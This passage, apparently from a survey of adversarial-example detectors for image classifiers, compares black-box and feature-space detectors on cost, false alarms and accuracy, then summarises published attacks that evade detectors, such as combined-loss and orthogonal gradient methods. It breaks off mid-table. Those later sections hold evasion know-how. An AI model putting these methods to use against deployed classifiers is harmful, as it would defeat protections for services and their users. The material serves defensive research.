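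Moitra and colleagues trained their three-layer detector in one to two hours on a single graphics card. It performed about as well when trained on 40% of the CIFAR-100 images as on all of them. Training also requires an adversarial copy of each image.

Adversarial samples become scarce when the protected classifier is robust. Han and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 1/255, and fooled it on only 4.92% of the images. The network labels 7,419 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so attacking all of these yields about 365 successful samples. They give this shortage as one reason detectors trained on attacks do worse with such networks.

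A builder without access to the classifier's gradients has to query it repeatedly to make adversarial samples. In Han and colleagues' tests on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the Square attack could use up to 5,000 queries per image and the Triangle Attack up to 500. At those limits, making 10,000 samples would take 50 million queries with Square or 5 million with Triangle. At the hypothetical price of $0.001 per query, that would cost $50,000 or $5,000. The owner's stateful detector might also flag the builder as an attacker.

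Training takes even more computation on larger images. Han and colleagues left one white-box detector, SID, out of their ImageNet tests because training its specially designed second classifier takes too much computation at that scale. The detector based on response profiles keeps its vision-language model fixed and trains only a small network, but the main evaluation required a separate detector for each of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The main experiments took about 70 hours, including the attacks and tests.

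### Memory

The survey's "very small" storage for kernel density and LID counts only the final classifier that combines the scores. The running detector also needs clean activations to compare with, or the images to recompute them. At four bytes per number, storage for CIFAR-10 might look like this:

| What the detector stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Moitra and colleagues' whole detector, 5,900 parameters | 24 kilobytes |
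| Ten class means and one covariance matrix for 512 activations | 1.1 megabytes |
| 512 activations for each of 50,000 training images | 102 megabytes |
| A vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, as in PID | 1.2 gigabytes |
| 65,536 activations for each of 50,000 training images | 13.1 gigabytes |

The smallest and second-largest entries both belong to black-box detectors, so the type of access is a poor guide to memory use. Memory depends more on whether the detector stores a summary of the clean data, as the Mahalanobis detector does, or all of the data, as deep *k*-nearest neighbours does.

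### A million inputs a day

Han and colleagues suggest setting PID's threshold at a fixed false-positive rate such as 5%, which is also common in tests of other detectors. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 95%:

- It catches 95 of the 100 adversarial inputs.
- It flags 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 49,995.

Only one alarm in 527 is caused by an adversarial input. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes 417 hours a day, which requires 52 people working eight-hour shifts. If the service rejects flagged inputs automatically, it blocks one legitimate request in twenty.

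The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean input in 10,500, for half of the alarms to be genuine. MagNet had one of the lowest rates in Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests, 0.77% on CIFAR-10, but would still raise about 7,700 false alarms a day. It also missed most of the attacks.

The usual test sets are too small to show whether a detector meets the stricter target. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.0095%, a tester needs about 31,500 clean images with no false alarms, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. The 200 clean images that Moitra and colleagues used to set their threshold are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

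One remedy is to send only flagged inputs to a second detector. Used this way, the 50-copy noise test would need 2.5 million extra queries a day instead of 50 million. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain. Real detectors often wrongly flag the same unusual images, so the second stage would probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

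Group tests fit this traffic poorly. A random group of 50 inputs contains 0.005 adversarial ones on average, so nearly every group with any adversarial inputs has just one among 49 clean ones. Group tests make more sense when an attacker sends many adversarial inputs close together.

### When the owner replaces the classifier

A new classifier can affect every detector that consults the old one, though not equally:

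| Detector | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A4D, Moitra and colleagues' detector | Nothing in principle, but test it on attacks against the new classifier |
| Stateful detection by input similarity | Nothing |
| PID | Threshold; perhaps the second network |
| Feature squeezing | Threshold and squeezer settings |
| Random noise | Adversarial samples and the classifier trained on them |
| Mahalanobis, LID | Clean activations, adversarial samples and layer weights |
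| Deep *k*-nearest neighbours | All stored activations and the calibration |

When the classifier changes, feature squeezing needs more than a new threshold because the best squeezers depend on the classifier. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues doubled the filter strength of non-local means when they moved from an ordinary VGG19 to an adversarially trained one. If an owner replaces a convolutional classifier with a vision transformer, PID's transformer may be too similar to the new classifier.

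Recomputing clean activations for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about two hours at 6 milliseconds per image. Making adversarial samples takes longer, since a ten-step attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes per image, and the builder has to repeat this for every attack in the detector's training set.

A hosted service may also change its model without telling customers. A customer who runs feature squeezing can check for this by periodically sending the same clean images and tracking how many score above the threshold.

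### What a third party can deploy alone

A customer or auditor with an ordinary account can run A4D, or PID with CLIP, without the owner's help. Feature squeezing also needs only queries. For the noise test, an outsider has to find a similar open model or pay for the queries used to make adversarial samples. AdvScan doesn't need the classifier's weights or activations, but it needs measurements from the chip, so it suits someone who controls the device rather than a customer of a remote service.

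An outsider can run a feature-space detector only if the owner shares the weights or sends activations with each answer. Sending 512 activations takes about 2 kilobytes per input, or 2 gigabytes a day for a million inputs. An early layer with 65,536 activations would take 262 gigabytes a day. The outsider would also need activations from clean inputs to calibrate the detector, and notice before each model change. The owner could instead run the detector and return only a suspicion score, but an auditor would then have to trust the owner's calibration.

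## Which kind detects more when the attacker does not know about it?

Neither kind of detector is consistently better when the attacker doesn't know about it. The result depends on the dataset and the attack, and detection rates often differ more between two detectors with the same access to the classifier than between two with different access.

The broadest like-for-like comparison is by Aldahdooh and colleagues, who tested eight detectors in 2021 against the same attacks on the same classifiers. It omits newer detectors and AutoAttack, which has since become a common test, and it uses small convolutional networks for three of its four datasets.

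### Eight detectors sorted by access

The survey groups its detectors by training data. If we group them by access instead, three are black-box and five read the classifier's internal features. Of the black-box detectors, feature squeezing uses the classifier's probabilities. Natural-scene statistics needs only the image, and so does MagNet here, because the survey tested only its reconstruction error.

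Each cell below gives the average detection rate and then the false-positive rate, in per cent. The attackers have full knowledge of the classifier, and the averages cover 17 to 19 attacks per dataset.

| Detector | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Black-box | 94.6 / 5.3 | 43.9 / 5.1 | 35.1 / 5.1 | 28.6 / 5.3 |
| MagNet | Black-box | 78.7 / 0.2 | 10.1 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
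| Natural-scene statistics | Black-box | 77.2 / 0.0 | 47.9 / 6.6 | 54.2 / 0.5 | 44.8 / 21.9 |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | Feature-space | 53.0 / 2.3 | 46.3 / 3.9 | 48.7 / 8.6 | 30.6 / 1.9 |
| LID | Feature-space | 76.1 / 1.2 | 67.1 / 10.0 | 58.5 / 10.8 | 45.9 / 8.1 |
| DNR | Feature-space | 67.2 / 10.0 | 27.2 / 10.0 | 34.5 / 10.0 | Not tested |
| SFAD | Feature-space | 90.0 / 10.8 | 51.7 / 10.9 | 49.8 / 11.0 | 35.5 / 16.4 |
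| NIC | Feature-space | 99.8 / 10.1 | 78.7 / 10.1 | 85.7 / 10.0 | 100 / 10.1 |

On MNIST, NIC detected nearly every attack but flagged one clean digit in ten. Feature squeezing detected 94.6% of attacks with about half as many false alarms, and natural-scene statistics detected 77.2% with no false alarms.

The black-box detectors do much worse on colour images. Feature squeezing caught 29% to 35% of CIFAR-10 images altered with the fast gradient sign method, depending on the perturbation size. It averaged 43.9% on CIFAR-10, about half the rate Xu and colleagues reported in the original paper at a similar false-positive rate. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the gap, because ten of the survey's 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 are versions of projected gradient descent or the basic iterative method, and the original tests included only one such attack.

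### Adjusting for unequal false alarms

The table can't be used to rank all eight detectors, because their false-positive rates differ and a detector that flags more inputs will usually catch more attacks. Most of the feature-space detectors ran at a false-positive rate of about 10%, and most of the black-box ones at 5% or less.

We can still estimate a range for a detector's detection rate at a different false-positive rate. If an operator ignored a random half of NIC's alarms, both of its rates on CIFAR-10 would fall by half, to about 39% detection at 5% false positives. A stricter threshold could do better than this, but it couldn't catch more than the original 78.7%. By the same reasoning, NIC's detection rate at feature squeezing's false-positive rate is between 39.6% and 78.7%. Feature squeezing caught 43.9%, which is within that range, so we can't tell from these data which is better.

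Some pairs do have a clear winner. At the false-positive rate of natural-scene statistics on CIFAR-10, NIC would catch at least 51.2% of attacks, compared with 47.9%. The adjustment also works in the other direction, since an operator can raise both rates by flagging extra inputs at random. Applying it to every pair of one black-box and one feature-space detector gives these results:

| Dataset | Black-box detector better | Feature-space detector better | Undecided |
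|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| SVHN | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Black-box detectors come out ahead on the two sets of digits, and feature-space detectors on Tiny-ImageNet. About half of the 57 pairs remain undecided.

NIC accounts for three of the nine feature-space wins on Tiny-ImageNet, but its results there are suspiciously good. It flagged every successful adversarial image from all 21 attacks, including one that only rotates and shifts the picture. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 44% of images from the weakest version of the fast gradient sign method. The team did not tune NIC's models, and the perfect Tiny-ImageNet result may come from the set-up rather than the method.

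The detectors also differed in their training data. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained LID and the kernel-density detector on each attack they were tested against, using 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. They trained the natural-scene statistics detector only on projected gradient descent, and the other five detectors only on clean images. LID's advantage over feature squeezing on Tiny-ImageNet could therefore come from its training, its access to the classifier's internal features, or both.

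LID and the kernel-density detector may be better than their results suggest. The kernel-density detector flagged no images, clean or adversarial, for seven of the 17 full-knowledge attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, and LID flagged none for five. Each detector uses a logistic regression trained with noisy images labeled as clean. If the regression can't separate the groups, it will tend to label everything clean, because that is correct for two thirds of the training examples. A lower threshold might have caught some of these attacks, but with more false alarms.

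### The best detector changes with the attack

Averages also hide large differences between attacks. The next table gives the percentage detection rates on CIFAR-10, with false-positive rates in the column headings. LID's false-positive rate varies because the team trained it separately for each attack.

| Attack | Feature squeezing (5.1%) | Natural-scene statistics (6.6%) | LID | SFAD (10.9%) | NIC (10.1%) |
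|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 29.3 | 87.6 | 53.0 at 3.8% | 67.9 | 43.6 |
| Projected gradient descent, L1 limit of 5 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 at 0.0% | 66.1 | 56.1 |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 limit of 0.25 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 30.5 at 16.8% | 35.0 | 72.2 |
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 8.2 | 57.1 | 94.4 at 1.8% | 29.5 | 100 |
| Saliency map attack | 78.2 | 47.1 | 82.3 at 3.7% | 95.0 | 51.6 |

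The L1 limit applies to the sum of all the changes to the image. A black-box detector does best in the first three rows, and a feature-space detector does best in the last two. The three versions of projected gradient descent show the contrast most clearly. With the small L1 and L2 limits, the altered images probably lie close to the decision boundary, where squeezing can undo the wrong label but the activations still look fairly normal. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain NIC's weaker results on these attacks in the same way. With the L∞ limit, the attack pushes images so far into the wrong class that squeezing fails, but their activations look unlike those of clean images.

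The survey's overall averages therefore depend on how many attacks of each type it included. A test with more small L1 and L2 attacks would have favoured feature squeezing, while more L∞ attacks would have favoured LID and NIC.

### Attacks made without the protected classifier

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested attackers with less knowledge of the classifier. Those with partial knowledge had its training data but not its architecture, so they attacked a substitute. For CIFAR-10, the substitute was the same network with one dropout layer added. Attackers with no inside knowledge used four other attacks: Square, HopSkipJump, an attack that changes a few pixels, and the one that rotates and shifts the image. The average detection rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

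| Detector | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | No inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 43.9 | 44.5 | 47.9 |
| MagNet | 10.1 | 13.8 | 24.5 |
| Natural-scene statistics | 47.9 | 46.8 | 22.8 |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | 46.3 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| LID | 67.1 | 30.4 | 88.8 |
| DNR | 27.2 | 29.3 | 45.5 |
| SFAD | 51.7 | 65.5 | 93.0 |
| NIC | 78.7 | Not tested | 58.2 |

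The first two columns cover nearly the same attacks, so comparing them shows the effect of making the attack on another network. Two feature-space detectors lost much of their accuracy. Against projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 8/255, LID's detection rate fell from 94.4% to 2.8%, and the kernel-density detector's fell from 92.3% to 1.9%. The false-positive rates are the same as in the full-knowledge tests, which suggests the team reused detectors trained on attacks against the protected classifier. Lu, Chen and Yu had also found LID ineffective against adversarial inputs made on another network.

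Feature squeezing did better against that attack, improving from 8.2% to 46.4%. This may be because images made on the substitute lie less deep in the protected classifier's wrong class, so their labels are easier to change. SFAD, which reads activations, also did better against attacks made on the substitute than against direct ones, so reading activations doesn't always make a detector fragile to substitute attacks.

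Feature-space detectors had the two best results on CIFAR-10 against attackers who did not know about the detector. LID caught 88.8% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.1%. Scaled down to match feature squeezing's lower false-positive rate, LID would still catch at least 63%, compared with 47.9% for feature squeezing. LID again had the advantage of training on each attack. SFAD, which did not have that advantage, caught 93% to 99% of these attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though with about 11% false positives.

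### Sixteen detectors designed for unusual inputs

A second comparison uses post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors, which are added to an already trained classifier and were designed to flag inputs unlike its training data rather than adversarial inputs. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 of them on adversarial images. It reports AUCs, so unequal false-positive rates are not a problem here.

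Six of the detectors score the logits or probabilities, though one of these, ODIN, also needs gradients to adjust the image first. The other ten use activations, sometimes together with the outputs. Two of those ten use versions of the Mahalanobis distance and behave so differently that they need their own column. The average AUCs, in per cent, are:

| Dataset and attack | Six that score outputs | Eight others that use activations | Two Mahalanobis detectors |
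|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 43.1 | 40.7 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 78.9 | 72.1 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 83.0 | 76.1 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-100, projected gradient descent | 27.6 | 26.2 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, fast gradient sign | 86.5 | 83.1 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 65.0 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet, projected gradient descent | 7.7 | 8.2 | 97.6 |
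| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 72.7 | 69.3 | 63.1 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 62.6 | 60.0 | 57.1 |

The classifier was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In eight of the nine rows, the detectors that use activations, apart from the Mahalanobis pair, did slightly worse than those that score outputs. The Mahalanobis detectors had no consistent advantage against two of the three attacks, but they were far better against projected gradient descent. The activations therefore contained useful information that most of the detectors reading them didn't extract.

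On ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 6% against projected gradient descent. They separated clean from adversarial images almost perfectly but with the labels swapped, because the attack made images look more typical than clean ones. Reversing their scores would detect this attack but would make them worse than chance against the fast gradient sign method.

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and describe even the two Mahalanobis detectors as only partly successful. Most of the 16 were designed to detect unusual photographs, not attacks, so the results are better evidence about how useful different sources of information are than about the best detector of either kind.

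### Comparisons by the authors of new detectors

Most of the recent evidence comes from papers that introduce a detector and compare it with older ones. Han and colleagues re-ran four methods to compare them with their own detector, PID. Two of the four, feature squeezing and DiffPure, were black-box. DiffPure removes adversarial changes with an image-generating diffusion model. The other two were SID, which trains a second classifier with different decision boundaries, and EPS-AD, which uses a diffusion model to score how natural an image is.

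The table compares SID and EPS-AD when trained on attacks made on the protected classifier and when trained on attacks made on a similar network. Access to the classifier is almost the only difference between the two tests. The figures are average AUCs over ten attack settings, in per cent.

| Dataset and classifier training | Rival | Attacks from a similar network | Attacks from the protected classifier | PID |
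|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | SID | 82.1 | 87.6 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | SID | 73.8 | 77.6 | 99.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | EPS-AD | 85.8 | 87.5 | 98.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | EPS-AD | 91.5 | 93.6 | 96.8 |

Access to the protected classifier raised average scores by about 2 to 5 points, much less than the usual gap between methods. Without that access, DiffPure scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 92.8% on ImageNet with ordinary classifiers, higher than SID and EPS-AD scored even with access. The experiment shows that training on the right attacks helps. But neither SID nor EPS-AD reads the protected classifier's activations when it runs, so PID's lead in these tables does not show that it beats feature-space detectors.

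Krakover and colleagues did include a feature-space rival. They re-implemented the Mahalanobis detector and compared it with A4D, their CLIP-based detector, using Tiny-ImageNet photographs. One version of the Mahalanobis detector was tuned to each attack and the other was not. They also tested a simple estimate of image noise that uses wavelets, a way of separating fine detail from coarse. The average AUCs, in per cent, were:

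| Classifier | A4D | Mahalanobis, tuned to each attack | Mahalanobis, not tuned to each attack | Wavelet noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 92.5 | 77.0 | 67.2 | 78.4 |
| ResNet34 | 93.3 | 78.9 | 38.9 | 78.3 |
| DeiT-Small | 92.5 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 76.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.0 | 88.9 | 83.4 | 72.9 |

For the last two classifiers, the Mahalanobis averages leave out AutoAttack. The wavelet estimate, which needs neither the classifier nor CLIP, roughly matched the tuned Mahalanobis detector on two classifiers and beat it on a third.

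The Mahalanobis results are far below those in the original paper. Against the basic iterative method on a 34-layer ResNet, the tuned version scored 77.3% and the untuned version 18.6%, while Lee and colleagues had reported about 99% with or without training on that attack. The original paper used CIFAR-10 and the later test used Tiny-ImageNet, so the dataset may explain some of the drop. The implementation may explain the rest, but neither paper's results show how much each contributed.

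Such comparisons tend to favour the new method even when researchers are careful. Researchers know their own detector well and develop it on the attacks and datasets used in the final tests. Krakover and colleagues chose A4D's phrases by their performance on validation images, while the Mahalanobis detector was run on networks it was not designed for. Han and colleagues tuned all four rivals for their best performance, but they had to convert DiffPure, originally a way to correct labels, into a detector. A new detector that loses to old ones is also less likely to be published, which adds to the bias.

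The results also depend on which detectors are compared. *FeatureLens* (2025) compares its detector, which uses only image features, with two others, one of which groups inputs by their activation patterns. It reports that both of the others did reasonably well on gradient-based attacks but much worse on DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images. That fits LID's failure on attacks from a substitute network, but two detectors can't represent all feature-space detectors. Kaul and colleagues compared their 2026 detector with six others, three of which date from 2017 or 2018: feature squeezing, MagNet and the Mahalanobis detector.

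Two other papers report strong results for detectors that use a network's internal computations. *NeuroTrace* (2026) represents each run of the classifier as a graph and reports AUCs above 96% for every attack it tested on CIFAR-10. The paper states that a broader comparison with detectors that don't use graphs is still needed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs of 98.2% against projected gradient descent, 97.2% against AutoAttack, 88.8% against Square and 88.0% against the fast gradient sign method.

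That second paper used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as Lorenz and colleagues did when they measured 84.5% for the Mahalanobis detector against projected gradient descent. The newer detector scored 14 points higher, but the results may not be comparable, because the two ResNet-18s may have been trained differently and the attacks may have differed in size and number of steps. Such differences reversed feature squeezing's results on ImageNet.

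### Does access predict accuracy?

A detector's level of access alone is a poor predictor of how much it detects. On CIFAR-10, the survey's four feature-space detectors with average false-positive rates of about 10% caught between 27% and 79% of the same full-knowledge attacks. Feature squeezing and natural-scene statistics, which are black-box, and the kernel-density detector, which reads activations, all caught between 44% and 48%, with false-positive rates between 4% and 7%.

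For some attacks, though, the type of access matters. *GraphRectify* concludes from earlier work that activations contain useful information beyond the classifier's confidence. The clearest support comes from attacks that push an input far into the wrong class. LID and the Mahalanobis detectors succeeded against these attacks, while most detectors that rely on the classifier's outputs failed. Yang and colleagues also had to extend their leave-one-out test to the middle layers to catch high-confidence attacks.

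A black-box detector can overcome this weakness by using information from another network, as PID does. PID's AUC was 98.5% against projected gradient descent with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.8% for feature squeezing. An owner who can read activations has more detectors to choose from, but a customer with a good second model may detect attacks just as well when the attacker does not know about the detector.

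## What remains when the attacker knows the detector?

Most detectors, whether they read the classifier's activations or only its outputs, fail against an attacker who knows about them. Researchers who have searched carefully for inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector misses have nearly always found them, usually close to the original image.

Feature squeezing uses only the classifier's probabilities, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier can compute gradients through the squeezers and the classifier together.

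### Ten detectors and one loss

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Using their own L2 attack, they measured how much larger the change to an image had to be when a detector was in place. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing it with another picture. Without a detector, the attacks needed an average L2 change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

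The principle is to combine classifier and detector into a single function and optimise that. If the detector is itself a network, the attacker can treat "adversarial" as one more class. Let *Z* be the classifier's logits and *D* the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the input. The combined network keeps the logits of the ordinary classes and gives the extra class the score

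(*D* + 1) · max *Z*

Suppose the largest logit is 5. If *D* is 0.4, the extra class scores 7 and becomes the combined network's output. If *D* is −0.4, the extra class scores 3 and the output is the classifier's own label. Any input that the combined network puts in the attacker's chosen class has therefore also passed the detector, and the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack can search for such an input.

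Attacking the kernel density detector requires a different loss, because the detector is a formula rather than a network. Carlini and Wagner add a penalty, max(−ln density − ε, 0), and set ε so that the penalty is zero once the altered image has a higher density than the median training image. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial input, then keeps altering it until the detector accepts it.

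Their attack on dropout uncertainty shows that a detector can seem to withstand attackers who know about it only because the first attack tried was weak. They first built the extra class from the uncertainty score, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. The score depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance it against the size of the change to the image. They then dropped the score from the loss. They fixed several copies of the network, each with different activations set to zero, and looked for an image that all the copies put in the chosen class, since the uncertainty is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

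### The results by access

Of the ten detectors, four are black-box, four need access to the network's internal features, and two modify the classifier. Changes in the last column are average L2 distances.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | | |
| Separate network that reads the image | Caught 98% on MNIST; poor on CIFAR-10 | Change rose from 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST |
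| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST only | Missed attacks confined to the main components |
| Statistical test on a set of images | Missed sets of 100 digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No special attack needed |
| Blurring the image before classification | Stopped 80% of low-confidence attacks on MNIST | No increase |
| **Feature-space** | | |
| Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork | Caught 81% at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Change rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
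| Li and Li's cascade | Flagged over 90% of clean images | No special attack needed |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST only | Change rose from 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout uncertainty | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| **Changed classifier** | | |
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; poor on CIFAR-10 | Change rose from 2.05 to 2.26 on MNIST |
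| Classifier that reads only the main components | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |

Several of these detectors failed even against attacks that weren't adapted to them. Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork caught 99% of images from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack, but Carlini and Wagner could not train a version that did better than 81% against their own attack. The kernel density detector relies on adversarial images having a lower density than their originals, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of them had a higher density.

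The detector based on principal components worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a handwritten digit are almost always black, and an attack usually brightens some of them slightly. The least important components consist mostly of these border pixels, so the attack shows up there. Photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10.

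Blurring fails because averaging each 3 × 3 patch is the same as adding a fixed convolutional layer in front of the classifier. The attacker adds that layer to their own copy of the classifier and runs the usual attack, which needs no larger change to the image than it would without the blur.

Attackers had to make the largest changes to defeat the feature-space detectors, but this may not be much of an advantage for white-box access. On MNIST, the changes that defeated kernel density were large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, defeating dropout raised the average change to 1.1, which was still invisible. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, that is about 0.02 per value, less than the limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) that many tests allow.

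### Does it help to hide the detector?

Keeping the detector's parameters secret is a weak protection because attacks often transfer between networks. Networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to place their boundaries in similar positions, so a change that crosses one network's boundary often crosses another's. An attacker who has built their own copy of the detector can improve the odds of transfer by pushing the input further than is needed to fool that copy.

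Carlini and Wagner tested whether attacks still work when the attacker and the defender train on different images. For the classifier with an extra class, each side trained its own copy on half of the MNIST data. Attacks built on the attacker's copy fooled the defender's copy 98% of the time, the same rate as without any defence, and the average change to the image rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. Metzen and colleagues' detector subnetwork did little better on MNIST when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Low-confidence attacks transferred 84% of the time, and high-confidence attacks transferred 98% of the time with a 28% larger change to the image.

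The kernel density detector was even easier to evade. The attacker estimated the density from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender used, and succeeded with the same average change to the inputs as an attacker who had full knowledge.

Dropout uncertainty was a partial exception because it draws new random numbers for every input, so even an attacker who knows the detector has to fool networks they cannot predict exactly. That is nearly the same task as making an attack transfer to another network, which on CIFAR-10 requires about four times the usual change. Secrecy was not the reason, since attacks computed on another copy succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with a 15% larger change. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

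These tests favoured transfer because the attacker and defender trained the same kind of model on similar data. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) caution that transfer needs a very similar source model and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Secrecy may therefore help more when the attacker cannot guess the classifier's design or obtain similar data.

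### Attacks that copy normal inputs

Later detectors relied on other differences between clean and adversarial inputs, and later attackers removed those differences too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that local intrinsic dimensionality is not an adequate defence. They also recommended counting an image as broken if any of several attacks breaks it. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, the classifier withstands both attacks on none of them, although testing with either attack alone would suggest 50%.

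Feature squeezing hinders gradient-based attacks because it rounds pixel values. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker applies the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but treats the pixel as unrounded when computing the gradient. For detectors that add random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

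Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, used these techniques to attack two older detectors as a comparison for their own. The detection rates at a false-positive rate of 10%, in per cent, were:

| Detector and dataset | Unaware attacker | Aware, projected gradient descent loss | Aware, Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 73.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
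| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The detection rates for detector-aware attacks are all below 10%, so the detectors flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones. These attacks had an L∞ limit of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255, and often visibly distorted the images. The table therefore doesn't show how well the detectors would do against detector-aware attacks with a smaller limit.

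*The Odds are Odd*, the test that measures which class gains from noise, reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues split its score into two parts. One is large when noise often changes the label, as it does for Carlini-Wagner images near the boundary. The other is large when the classifier is unusually confident, as it is for images from projected gradient descent. Standard attacks produce one of these abnormalities, but an attacker doesn't have to produce either.

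The attack by Tramèr and colleagues changes an image until its logits match those of a clean image from another class. If a dog photograph is matched to a cat photograph this way, the classifier labels it a cat and is about as confident as it would be on a real cat. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each of its tests needs a looser threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate down. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, detection fell to 0%.

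Adversarial training of the classifier might make this attack harder. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is difficult to make an image match another class's logits on such a classifier, but they did not test one with this detector.

### Two goals that pull in different directions

An attack on the classifier and detector together can fail even when some input would fool both. The usual method optimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, but the right weight may differ from image to image and from step to step. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call the typical failure perturbation waste. The attack uses its limited perturbation to make the image look extremely normal to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly.

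Their first remedy is to work on one goal at a time. Each step pushes the classifier toward the target label if it doesn't yet give that label, and otherwise lowers the detector's score. A second version also prevents each step from undoing the last. Suppose an image has only two pixels. The best direction for fooling the classifier is (3, 1), and the best direction for lowering the detector's score is (−1, 1). A step along (3, 1) would raise the detector's score, because the dot product of the two directions is −2. Subtracting the part of (3, 1) that lies along the detector's direction leaves (2, 2). This still helps to fool the classifier and, for a small step, leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

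The attack broke four detectors that nobody had broken before. Two of them, dense-layer analysis and a "honeypot" detector, read activations. The honeypot detector plants weaknesses in the classifier during training and recognises attacks that exploit them. The other two were SID, which uses a second classifier with different boundaries, and a detector that uses methods from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. For all four, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 50%.

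At an L∞ limit of 0.01, the original honeypot paper reported that attacks succeed 2% of the time. Both new versions succeeded at least 99.8% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. The second version's advantage appeared when Bryniarski and colleagues let the detector flag half of all clean images. Working on one goal at a time then succeeded 50.5% of the time, and also protecting earlier progress raised that to 93%.

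### A noise test combined with a gradient test

Yu and colleagues tried to build a detector whose tests conflict, so that an attacker who passes one fails the other. It makes two kinds of check:

- It adds Gaussian noise to the input and flags it if the class probabilities change too much.
- It runs a gradient attack on the input and flags it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label.

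One test checks whether random noise changes an image's label, and the other counts the steps a gradient attack needs to change it. A clean photograph usually passes both, because noise rarely changes its label and a gradient attack changes it quickly. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary fails the noise test. If the attacker pushes the image deeper into the wrong class to resist noise, the gradient test needs more steps to change its label. The gradient test requires white-box access to the classifier, so a black-box detector can use only the noise test.

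The team's own detector-aware attack on ImageNet seemed to confirm the conflict. The table gives detection rates in per cent for the projected gradient descent loss, at a 20% false-positive rate for each test and for the combination. The gradient column covers attacks towards a chosen class, and the learning rate sets the size of the attacker's steps.

| Attacker's learning rate | Noise test | Gradient test | Combined |
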